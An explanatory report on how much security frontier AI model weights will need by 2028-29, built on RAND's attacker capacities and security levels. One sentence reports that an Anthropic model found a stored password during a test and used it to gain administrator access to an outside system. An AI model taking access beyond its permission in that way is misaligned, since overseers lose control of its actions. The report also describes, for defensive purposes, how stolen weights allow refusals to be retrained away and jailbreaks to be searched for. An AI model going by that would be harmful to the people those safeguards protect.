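# How much security frontier AI models will need by 2028 or 2029, and how to judge it

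## What model weights are and why theft matters

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how an artificial intelligence (AI) model responds to an input. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of them or more. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with those files and suitable computers can run the model without its developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models secret and sell access to the running models instead. These are frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Both criminals and foreign intelligence services have reasons to want a copy of the weights.

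Developers' security staff need to know how much protection the weights need, and so do the governments, investors and insurers who have to judge the developers. Timing matters too, because models grow more capable each year, while some of the strongest protections, such as secure hardware supply chains, would probably take years to build, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from RAND (2024), a non-profit American research organisation whose team interviewed 32 people, including security staff from frontier AI companies and government, about how to keep weights from being stolen.

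### The file and its copies

A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations, and weights, which are the numbers those operations use. Training starts with arbitrary weights. Software repeatedly feeds the model text, measures how far its predictions miss, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Running the finished model is called inference. A computer splits the input into tokens (pieces of words, about four for every three words) and uses the architecture and weights to compute the next token, then the one after. Inference doesn't require the training data or the training code, so the weights are worth stealing on their own.

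Frontier models take up terabytes of storage, and RAND expects them to grow substantially. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes. An intruder who has reached the files can send that much over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. If the developer imposes an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a system in a given time, the copy takes longer. At ten gigabytes a day it takes 200 days, and somebody may notice. The size also rules out some other routes. Nobody can memorise terabytes or pass them on in conversation, as Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich point out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

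A developer holds many copies of a model's weights. During training, the chips keep the weights in memory, and software regularly saves a copy, called a checkpoint, to storage so that a hardware failure does not lose weeks of work. A late checkpoint is nearly as valuable as the finished model. Researchers load checkpoints onto other machines to test them, fine-tune them (train them a little further for some purpose) or make smaller versions. Once the model is on sale, each group of servers that answers customers needs a full copy in memory, and a popular model runs on many such groups, often in buildings owned by another company. For example, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to lease 4.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity from Oracle at several American sites, according to Capacity Media's *OpenAI tightens security after DeepSeek copy claims*.

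Customers also expect the service to be always online, so the developer cannot simply cut the servers off from the internet. But few people or programs need to read the file itself. Customers and most staff only need to send the model inputs and receive outputs, and an interface can allow that while still making the weights hard to copy. RAND gives this as one of several reasons why weights are easier to protect than the architecture or the training data. The architecture is a much smaller piece of information that many more people need to know, and training data often come from public sources or commercial sellers, so the developer does not fully control them.

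### What a thief gains

The case for treating weights as the main asset is that training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief who has the weights also needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. The weights already incorporate the results of the data, training runs and improvements in method that went into the model, so the thief doesn't have to repeat that work.

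Training has since become more expensive. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) puts it at billions, including specialist staff and infrastructure. The cost of running a model is less certain than RAND's figure of a fraction of a cent suggests, because the largest recent models need far more computing per answer. Anthropic's draft announcement of Claude Mythos described the model as very expensive to serve, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). A group that wanted help with a single cyberattack could still run a stolen model on a modest number of chips, but a state that wanted to offer it to its whole economy would need data centres.

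The thief's gain also depends on what is available for free. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a theft could wipe out years of technological advantage. That is hard to reconcile with a lead of under one year, at least for a model already on sale. It is more plausible for a model that the developer has not yet released, or for abilities that benchmarks measure badly. In either case, stolen weights lose value as newer models, some of them free, catch up.

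### Why the developer cannot undo a theft

A developer cannot revoke stolen weights the way a company can change a stolen password. It can train a better model, but the stolen one keeps all its abilities, and even with a court order or treaty, nobody can confirm that every copy has been deleted.

The best evidence on this point comes from models that developers released deliberately. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that determined users can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The standard example is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. Its hosts eventually withdrew it after researchers discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material, but it still circulates widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. A spy agency would presumably keep a stolen model to itself, so copies would not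 spread in the same way, and the developer might never learn of the theft.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without some of the developer's safeguards, because software that screens inputs and outputs and staff who watch for misuse are not part of the weights. In 2026, Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts. This response depended on the model running on a system that Anthropic controlled, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains.

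Other safeguards are copied along with the weights, because the developer built them in by training the model to refuse certain requests. But anyone who holds the weights can remove these refusals with a short round of further training on harmful examples. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering dangerous material out of the training data can prevent such retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later, though it may also reduce useful abilities. OpenAI said that versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models which it had deliberately retrained for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. OpenAI had prepared those models for publication, however, whereas a thief would take a model that its developer never meant to release, and would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that make a company careful with it.

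A security requirement should also account for the risk that the theft of one model weakens the defences of its successors. An attacker who has a model's weights can search at leisure for inputs that defeat its safeguards, and those inputs may also work on similar closed models.

### Theft, sabotage and lost know-how

Theft of weights is a loss of confidentiality, in which someone obtains a copy but the original still works. A saboteur damages the original, and might do so by altering the weights or the training data so that the model fails or misbehaves in some hidden way. Saboteurs might also tamper with power and cooling equipment to stop a training run. Limits on the data leaving a data centre don't prevent sabotage, because the attacker only needs to change things inside. RAND deliberately left sabotage out of its study, so meeting a level on its scale shows little about whether a developer's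 models are intact. IAPS treats theft and sabotage together, since equipment tampered with before installation can be used for spying or sabotage.

Unlike weights, algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, are small enough for an engineer to carry to a competitor in her head, and many employees need them for their daily work. Someone who obtains them still has to pay for a training run but can also use them to build the next model, whereas stolen weights yield one finished model. Companies protect these insights mostly with rules about who may see and discuss them. Capacity Media reports that OpenAI's "information tenting" limits who may see sensitive algorithms, and that during the development of its o1 model, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, requires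 neither the weights nor the know-how, so stronger security for the weights does not prevent it.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, guarding its own copies against theft is pointless because anyone can download them. RAND therefore excludes such models from its scope, and it argues that the decision to publish should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access. The developer may still want to protect its copies from tampering, and a version that it trains further and keeps private has new weights that can be stolen.

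### The record of leaks and breaches

The best-known losses so far were leaks. Meta's LLaMA, which the company was sharing with approved researchers, appeared online in March 2023. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a developer permanently lost control of one of the most capable models of its time. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights by an intruder as of December 2025.

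In 2026 there were breaches close to the weights, but no public confirmation that anyone had stolen them. In March a wrong setting in Anthropic's content management system exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including the Mythos drafts. In April members of a private Discord group used Mythos, which Anthropic was offering only to selected partners. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they relied on a contractor's credentials and details from a breach at another company. Landymore, in *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Dangerous New Mythos AI*, reports that they guessed where the model was from the way Anthropic had stored earlier ones. Anthropic said that it was investigating and had found no sign of damage to its own systems. Anthropic could end the group's use of the running model by closing the account, which would not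 have worked if the group had held the weights.

Concern rose towards the end of the year. Anthropic disclosed in its filing for a stock-market listing that it had postponed training a new model for more than a month to better protect its weights and intellectual property from theft, according to UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for over a month*. On 4 December the Financial Times wrote that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, which would leave both open to espionage by capable states. The Financial Times article contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account.

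An empty public record is weak evidence that nothing has happened. According to IAPS, most AI companies have had no duty to report break-ins, and OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone and had no ties to a foreign government. A competent intelligence service would also try to leave no trace. Several of these cases began with a person or supplier to whom the developer had given legitimate access, which suggests looking there first.

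### Terms, and what a requirement must settle

An outsider who wants the file must first reach a machine that can read it. A zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor doesn't know about or hasn't fixed, makes this easier because the developer has no patch to install. An insider threat is harm done by a person or AI system with legitimate access, so it doesn't require a flaw. The idea of an AI system doing such harm is no longer far-fetched. According to UA.News, one of Anthropic's models found a stored password during a security test and used it to gain administrator privileges on an outside company's system.

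A developer can use network isolation against both, which means cutting a system off from the internet and other networks or permitting only a few approved connections. Encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but ordinary chips have to decrypt the weights before calculating with them. Encryption in use, or confidential computing, uses hardware to protect data during processing as well, even from the machine's operator. A security control is any specific measure of this kind that a developer can put in place and somebody can check. Red-teaming tests the controls by attacking them with the owner's consent. In October 2026, red-teamers got into Slack, the chat system Anthropic's staff use, through flaws in other companies' products, as thezvi recounts in *AI #192*.

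Anyone writing a security requirement for a frontier developer first has to decide whether it covers only the weights of released models or also the checkpoints, the integrity of training and the know-how. They have to name the attacker they assume and set a matching level of defence, since measures that stop a lone criminal will not stop an intelligence service. They also have to set a date that leaves enough time to put each measure in place, and decide who will check the result and how. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the ratings of December 2026 reached the public through two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify them.

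## The attackers, ranked by what they can do

A security requirement has to specify the kind of attacker, and "hackers" or "a state" is too vague, because a state can assign two people to a target or a thousand. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* ranks attacking operations by the people, time and money that go into them, using five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each category includes all the capabilities of those below it.

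| Category | People | Time | Budget | Head start | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professionals; hacker groups on low-priority targets |
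| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
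| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

The budget is only for the operation. At OC4, $10 million for 100 people over a year is $100,000 each, which would barely pay their salaries. Much of the danger comes from what a state already has, such as legal cover for its agents and the ability to intercept communications.

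The actors in the last column are examples, and the definition takes precedence where the two conflict. An experienced criminal who sends the same attack to thousands of companies, hoping it works on one, counts as OC1. Judging attackers by who they are can also make them look too weak. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, broke into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. A single state may run many OC4 operations in a year but save OC5 for a few targets, so whoever writes the requirement has to consider both what the state can do and how much it wants this developer's weights.

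OC3 is the most mixed category because it includes both insiders and outside gangs. A senior researcher who decides to copy the weights may have no budget and little hacking skill, but she already has access that a gang would spend months trying to get. RAND groups them together because defending against either takes a similar investment, though some of the measures differ. The categories are cumulative, so a requirement to defend against OC4 also covers insiders.

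### The scale of state operations

The public evidence on what states spend and do is patchy and mostly old. RAND cites a Washington Post report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of "implants" (hidden devices or programs). The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training. In 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. North Korea allegedly spends 10% to 20% of its military budget, or about $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations.

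None of these is a neutral count. The FBI director, for example, was testifying to the congressional committee that sets his agency's budget, and the North Korean figure comes from a 2015 BBC report on a defector's warnings. The figures still roughly match RAND's categories in size. The American sum of $3.7 billion would pay for 370 OC4 operations at full budget but fewer than four at OC5, which fits the description of OC5 as a handful.

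RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, which could mean each nation or all of them together. Dean (2025) takes it as a worldwide total in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. The 231 American operations of 2011 support the per-nation reading only if most of them were as large as OC4, and nobody outside government knows whether they were.

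There is better evidence that determined states get what they want. According to the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, China stole many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter, a project with more than $50 billion in intellectual property. RAND lists Google, Microsoft and several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

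### How RAND built its assessment

RAND's team interviewed 32 people to learn which methods of attack each category of attacker could use. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security jobs. Six were government security specialists, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats.

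From these interviews and published sources, the team listed 38 attack vectors, each a distinct way of getting closer to the weights. The team included a vector if it found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several of them testified to cases that had never become public.

The 38 vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code (4 vectors)
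- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords (4)
- undermining the access control system itself (4)
- bypassing the main security system altogether (3)
- attacks specific to AI (5)
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps (3)
- unauthorised physical access (7)
- supply chain attacks (3)
- human intelligence, which means working through people (5)

The experts then scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector was for each of the five capacities. The team showed them its tentative scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where the experts could argue with each other. It threw out opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that criminals couldn't do something they had already done. This rule mostly removes low scores, because a real case can prove that an attack is possible, but a lack of cases can't prove that it's impossible.

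### What a score means

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. This is the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with only the security everyone can easily get. If the vector is beating a particular defence, such as a tamper-resistant chip, the score assumes that the company has that defence.

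RAND defines success as completing one step that brings the attacker closer to the weights. In the breach of LastPass, a password manager, the attackers first exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. They then installed a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, and used the employee's password to reach sensitive company material. The first step counts as a success under this definition, even though it alone gave the attackers none of the company's secrets.

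So a 5 doesn't mean there is an 80% chance of losing the weights. An operation that needed three independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, would complete all three only 22% of the time. But an attacker who fails at one vector can try another, and RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another.

The score also reflects whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks. Seizing a data centre with soldiers scores only 1 at OC4 and 2 at OC5 because it would be enormously costly and would probably bring retaliation, though RAND doesn't think it would be very hard for a state.

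RAND is inconsistent about whose ability the score measures. A note under its table of scores refers to an arbitrary actor in the category, but the accompanying explanation refers to the most capable one. The difference matters most at OC3, where an insider and an outside gang are good at different things.

### Four vectors and their cases

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
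| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Attacks through services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Attackers can buy a zero-day for $10,000 to $2.5 million, depending on the platform. The cheapest would use up an OC2 operation's whole budget, while an OC3 operation could afford several, which helps explain the jump in the scores. In Operation Triangulation, attackers used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky. Zero-days can stay useful for years; a 2017 RAND study put the median time from an exploit developer finding one to an outsider detecting it at five years.

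A state may also have dozens of zero-days at once, and RAND scores this separately, at 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Layered defences that can stop an attacker with two zero-days may not stop one with 50. RAND expects China's government to know about most of the flaws that people in China report, because Chinese law requires them to tell the state before they tell the vendor.

Physical access can be much less sophisticated. At Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, attackers posing as overnight cleaners put keyloggers on the bank's computers to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Encryption is a weak defence against keyloggers, since a legitimate user will eventually type in the password. A USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a device costs only $180. A capable attacker can also hire local criminals anonymously and so run almost no risk of arrest.

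In a supply chain attack, the attacker goes through somebody the victim relies on, so an AI developer can be breached without making a mistake of its own. Thieves took the financial information of 110 million customers of the American retailer Target after breaking into its heating and ventilation contractor, which had access to Target's network. The SolarWinds attack, which went through a supplier of network software, reached Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and the Pentagon.

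The human intelligence case with the most public detail is Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's nuclear programme. According to Yahoo News, the people behind it set up several front companies to get one mechanic into Natanz with an infected USB device, and they attacked five suppliers beforehand. RAND lists the case under suppliers, but the method is close to candidate placement, because both put the attacker's own person inside. The operation also used at least four zero-days, so a real attack can combine several categories.

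States also recruit people who already work for the target. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the staff with access to a leading American developer's secrets are leaking them, as spies or under coercion, and that the share peaks at 1% in 2026. He bases the 0.5% on the number of spies among the 1,000 or so most important people in the Manhattan Project. This is a guess from a single historical case, but it suggests that a developer with hundreds of trusted staff shouldn't assume they are all loyal.

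Dean also thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might buy important algorithmic insights. RAND's experts gave bribery the lowest score for OC2, which has up to $10,000 to spend, and a 4 for OC3. Both estimates can be right, because a cleaner could photograph a whiteboard but would struggle to steal terabytes of weights.

### What only states can do

Eight vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for the two state-level categories, so a developer that only has to stop criminals and insiders can largely ignore these vectors.

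| Vector | What the attacker does | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional backdoors | Plants a flaw in a security product or standard | 2 | 2 |
| Model extraction | Works out weights from a model's answers | 2 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks | Infers secrets from power use, sound or radio signals | 2 | 3 |
| Evading physical access control | Defeats digital locks, cameras and alarms | 3 | 5 |
| Penetrating hardware security | Gets data out of tamper-resistant chips | 2 | 3 |
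| Armed break-in | Sends in a trained team that may use violence | 2 | 4 |
| Candidate placement | Gets an agent hired | 3 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage | Uses influence over the developer as an organisation | 3 | 5 |

By the same rule, RAND's scores give a ninth method, military takeover, and its summary puts the total at "about a dozen", so the count depends on the cutoff. The best-known backdoor case, Operation Rubicon, shows why these methods are out of reach for a criminal gang. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption it sold to dozens of countries.

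Some of the other scores are harder to reconcile with the cases RAND cites. Its example of an armed break-in is a robbery at a Chicago data facility, the fourth break-in there in two years, in which thieves overpowered the guard and took server equipment worth thousands of dollars. Activists without state backing got into hundreds of thousands of Verkada security cameras. Researchers have extracted part of the weights of several OpenAI models using ordinary customer access. None of these people was after a frontier model's full weights, which may be why the scores stay at 1. But a score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, so developers shouldn't read it as "impossible".

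States are also better at ordinary methods. An OC3 operation scores 5 on two of the 38 attack vectors, an OC4 operation on nine and an OC5 operation on 20. The nine at OC4 include tricking employees, exploiting flaws that already have a fix, and finding a forgotten copy of sensitive data. Security requirements that focused on exotic spycraft would miss most of what an intelligence agency is likely to try first.

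### Where the experts disagreed

The experts mostly agreed about digital break-ins and about what OC1 to OC3 could do, and they came to agree that insiders are a significant source of risk. Their answers varied much more on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and wiretaps, and on OC4 and OC5 in general. The scores are therefore least certain for OC4 and OC5, the attackers that worry governments most. The experts disagreed especially about side channels and access to zero-days at scale. Opinions on model extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

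A later RAND study gives some idea of how stable these judgements are. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts about the theft of know-how, using the same five capacities and a list of 44 vectors. The experts considered human intelligence the greatest threat. They also judged several vectors feasible even for amateurs, including attacks through the software supply chain, for which the 2024 experts had given amateurs a score of 1.

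Part of the difference comes from the target, because know-how is spread across many more people and devices than weights are. The scoring also changed, with the later experts answering yes or no for each vector and the team converting the combined answers to a five-point scale. A 5 would mean that nearly everyone said yes, even if each of them thought the attack would work only half the time. The two sets of scores look alike but measure different things, so averaging them or reading a trend into them would be misleading.

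### Repeated attempts

RAND's scores are for a single operation, but a valuable target will attract many. If n independent operations each succeed with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Dean counts a developer as robustly defended if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attempt to steal the weights in under two months. If an attacker has a 5% chance of success in each operation, the chance of at least one theft over 20 independent operations is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. It passes 50% at the 14th operation and is over 99% after 100. To keep the total risk over 20 operations down to 5%, the developer would have to limit the chance of theft in each one to about 0.26%, or one in 390.

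A requirement to "withstand OC4" therefore means little unless it specifies how many OC4 operations the developer should expect. Nobody has published a good estimate. RAND's figure of more than 100 a year covers operations against all of the states' targets, and the share aimed at any one AI company is unknown.

The formula works only if the operations are independent, and real ones seldom are. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer has a serious weakness it doesn't know about. Each operation has a 50% chance of success if the weakness exists and no chance if it doesn't. Each operation still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one theft in 20 operations is about 10% instead of 64%. In the extreme case where all 20 succeed or fail together, it is 5%.

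When attempts depend on a shared weakness, it is less likely that any theft happens, but the expected number of thefts is still one, as in every other version. If the weakness exists, about ten of the 20 operations will succeed, and several states may end up with copies.

The risk also depends on what each side learns from earlier attempts. If attackers learned enough from each failure to raise their next chance of success by one percentage point, the risk over 20 attempts would climb to about 96%. If the developer noticed each attempt and fixed the weakness it exploited, the risk would fall below 64%. How quickly a developer detects attempts and fixes weaknesses can matter as much as the strength of its initial defences.

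### Whether the scores are too low

RAND gives several reasons to think its scores understate what states can do, most of them related to secrecy. Several of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of known cases will be too low. States can also be far ahead of public research. When academics published a powerful code-breaking technique called differential cryptanalysis in the late 1980s, IBM and the US National Security Agency had known of it since at least 1974. RAND assumes that there are attack vectors today that its experts have never heard of.

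Cost estimates can mislead in the same direction. A state that already has a flaw in the Chrome browser can use it again for very little, so the $500,000 it might cost to find or buy one doesn't mean that few attackers would use it against a single company. Each use does add to the risk that somebody will notice. The scores also assume a foreign state working in secret. A developer would have a much harder time defending itself against its own government if that government were willing to use its legal and physical power at home.

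The scores date from 2024, and RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change very rapidly, including phishing and all five attacks specific to AI. It suspected that AI tools would help with targeted phishing before most other attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a developer's own AI assistants might show employees information they aren't cleared to see.

However, a frontier developer should have better security than the average technology company in the scores, so any single method is probably less likely to work against it than the scores suggest. RAND's reasons also mostly concern attacks missing from the list, which matter far more to a developer facing OC5 than to one facing criminals.

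Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, so some of the average scores may rest on a few opinions. RAND also gives no ranges, so a score of 3 could mean that everyone said 3, or that half said 1 and half said 5. In the second case nobody believes the average, and a developer that plans for it will do either too much or far too little. For the vectors that divided the experts, it makes more sense to set the requirement by asking which camp it would be worse to wrongly dismiss.

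## The five security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the operations that a system should stop. Each level corresponds to one of RAND's five categories of attacker, SL1 to OC1, SL2 to OC2 and so on.

| Level | What the system should do | Main change from the level below | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "Can likely thwart" amateur attempts (OC1) | Protections that come with modern devices and cloud services | No set number |
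| SL2 | "Can likely thwart" most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Standard good practice, applied everywhere | No set number |
| SL3 | "Can likely thwart" cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | Few copies of the weights, and nobody reads them directly | 2 |
| SL4 | "Can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Critical protections move into hardware | 4 |
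| SL5 | "Could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 attacks, the top priorities of the most capable states | The weights are isolated from outside networks | 8 |

A system at SL4 must be likely to stop the attackers, but at SL5, the highest level, the claim that it would stop them only has to be plausible. Two reviewers could therefore agree that a system meets the definition of SL5 but disagree about whether it would survive a top-priority operation.

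The word "most" in the definitions of SL2, SL4 and SL5 is also imprecise, because RAND doesn't attach a percentage to it. A system that had its weights stolen in 40 out of 100 OC4 operations would still have stopped most of them. A requirement that specifies SL4 should also state how often the defence may fail.

### From a level to a list of measures

Each level describes a result, which is hard to observe because a system that has defeated every attack can look the same from outside as one that no capable attacker has targeted. RAND therefore gives each level a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures it estimates are needed to achieve that result. The benchmarks cover five settings: training, research, the developer's own use of the model, the public service, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises.

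RAND started with a rule for assigning measures to levels. A measure against an attack vector goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for feasibility on that vector. For example, attacks through a company's suppliers score 2 at OC2, so supplier security reviews start at SL2. Getting an agent hired scores 1 up to OC3 and rises to 3 at OC4, so the strictest staff vetting starts at SL4.

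The rule leaves a gap because a score of 1 still allows up to a 20% chance of success. It also gives little guidance on measures that work against many vectors, or only in combination. RAND took its drafts back to the experts several times and adjusted them by judgement. RAND justifies the requirement for independent layers partly by zero-days. That requirement starts only at SL3, although individual zero-days already score 2 at OC2.

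The evidence that the measures listed for a level will achieve that level of security is mainly expert opinion. RAND says its benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and it expects to have to correct them. A developer could carry out every measure on the SL3 list and still fall short of SL3, perhaps because of something unusual about its own systems. It could also reach SL3 with slightly different measures.

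RAND accepted this risk because general frameworks, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), increasingly let each organisation define its own requirements. Two companies can then reach very different conclusions about how much security is enough. That may be acceptable if only their own money is at stake, but the theft of a dangerous model could harm people who had no say in the decision.

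### SL1 to SL3: good practice, then an attacker inside

A developer can meet much of SL1 by using modern laptops and a standard cloud provider. The developer also encrypts the weights, logs who opens them and requires a second proof of identity, such as a texted code, when staff log in. The security team may be one person. RAND considers this insufficient to reliably stop anyone but the most trivial attackers.

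Most of the measures at SL2 would be familiar to a security professional. They are hard to apply everywhere, but gaps matter because an opportunistic attacker looks for a server or mailbox that somebody forgot. The developer moves the weights from laptops to servers and replaces text-message login codes with hardware security keys, which are much harder to defeat with a fake login page. It hires outsiders to test its defences and sends its staff fake phishing emails. Researchers may still copy the weights to other servers, but every copy has to meet the same requirements, and the developer either blocks copies that don't or regularly searches for them.

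The whole relevant development team can still have access at SL2. The benchmark doesn't cover insider threats, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

SL3 is designed for an attacker who already has access or abilities that the developer didn't expect. She may be an employee, have a zero-day, or have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. The developer therefore has to limit what insiders can do as well as keep strangers out. It stores the weights in a few centrally managed places and no longer lets researchers make extra copies. Even authorised staff may use the weights only through restricted interfaces that make copying them difficult. RAND notes that many existing research workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings, would fail this requirement because they give full access to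 the weights.

### SL4 and SL5: hardware, then isolation

An attacker with dozens of zero-days may be able to take over any ordinary program, including the one that enforces the security rules. At SL4 the developer therefore builds the most important rules into hardware that software can't override. It keeps the weights in a physically separate setup, which may be one machine or a whole data centre, and connects it to the outside through limited-capacity cables. Requests pass through specialised chips that can't run arbitrary programs. Activity logs travel over a one-way link to a separate network, so an intruder can't edit them.

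SL4 also includes confidential computing. A protected part of the chip generates the encryption key for the weights and never releases it. That part runs only approved code, which can return the model's answers but not the weights. RAND wrote in 2024 that the versions for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, did not protect against physical attacks.

These measures slow ordinary work. Anyone who changes the code that controls access to the weights has to wait at least 24 hours, so that colleagues can spot and block a malicious change. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the security review because it depends on so much other code. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't provide the isolation that SL4 needs. The security team can veto products and networks, and the developer vets its investors because a state could use an investment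 to gain influence.

At SL5 the developer has two ways to store the weights. For training and much of the research, it can use a network with no connection to the outside world. Several people must approve any data taken off it, and the total may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month. For a model that serves customers, RAND proposes a new device based on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that stores secret keys and uses them without revealing them. The new device would store the weights and run the model but have no function for releasing them. RAND knew of no such device and said that SL5 was not currently possible.

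SL5 puts security ahead of keeping the service running. If the isolated system breaks down, staff are not allowed to connect an outside device to find the fault. If they lose a key, the data it protects are gone for good. Nobody may work with the system alone, and armed guards protect the area.

Even a supposedly isolated network can have unintended connections. One of RAND's experts said that tests on classified networks find about 300 unintended communications with the internet a year. RAND also cites a study by the security company ESET that found 17 sets of malware, over 15 years, built to use USB devices to cross the gap between isolated networks and other systems. Terabytes of weights are harder to get out this way than a few documents, but an encryption key is small enough to get out easily.

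Some requirements rise in steps that are easy to compare:

| Requirement | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to install security updates on staff devices | 2 weeks | 7 days | 2 days if critical | Same as SL3 |
| Security team | Possibly one person | Qualified people on call at all times | Two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger | About 100 people or more |
| Outside testers | None required | An accredited organisation | An elite team with access to code and employee credentials | A team with a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services |

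The figures for security team size fit small developers better than large ones. A company with more than 2,000 employees already needs over 100 security staff at SL3, so the SL4 figure adds no further requirement. RAND does ask for more staff with direct experience of highly capable state attackers at SL4, at least ten compared with at least one at SL3.

### Why the number of layers doubles

RAND defines an independent security layer as one that should hold even if an attacker has completely defeated all the others. For example, a cable with very low capacity still slows theft when the attacker controls every computer behind it. Reviewers test each layer separately and treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system, even if the others held. RAND asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

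If an attacker has to get through k layers and beats each one independently with probability p, the chance of getting through all of them is p^k. A criminal group that beats each layer 24% of the time gets through two layers about 6% of the time. An intelligence agency with more zero-days might beat each layer 49% of the time, so the developer would need four layers to keep the risk at about 6%. Against an operation that beats each layer 70% of the time, the developer would need eight. These percentages are invented, but they show how a developer can compensate for a much stronger attacker by doubling the layers.

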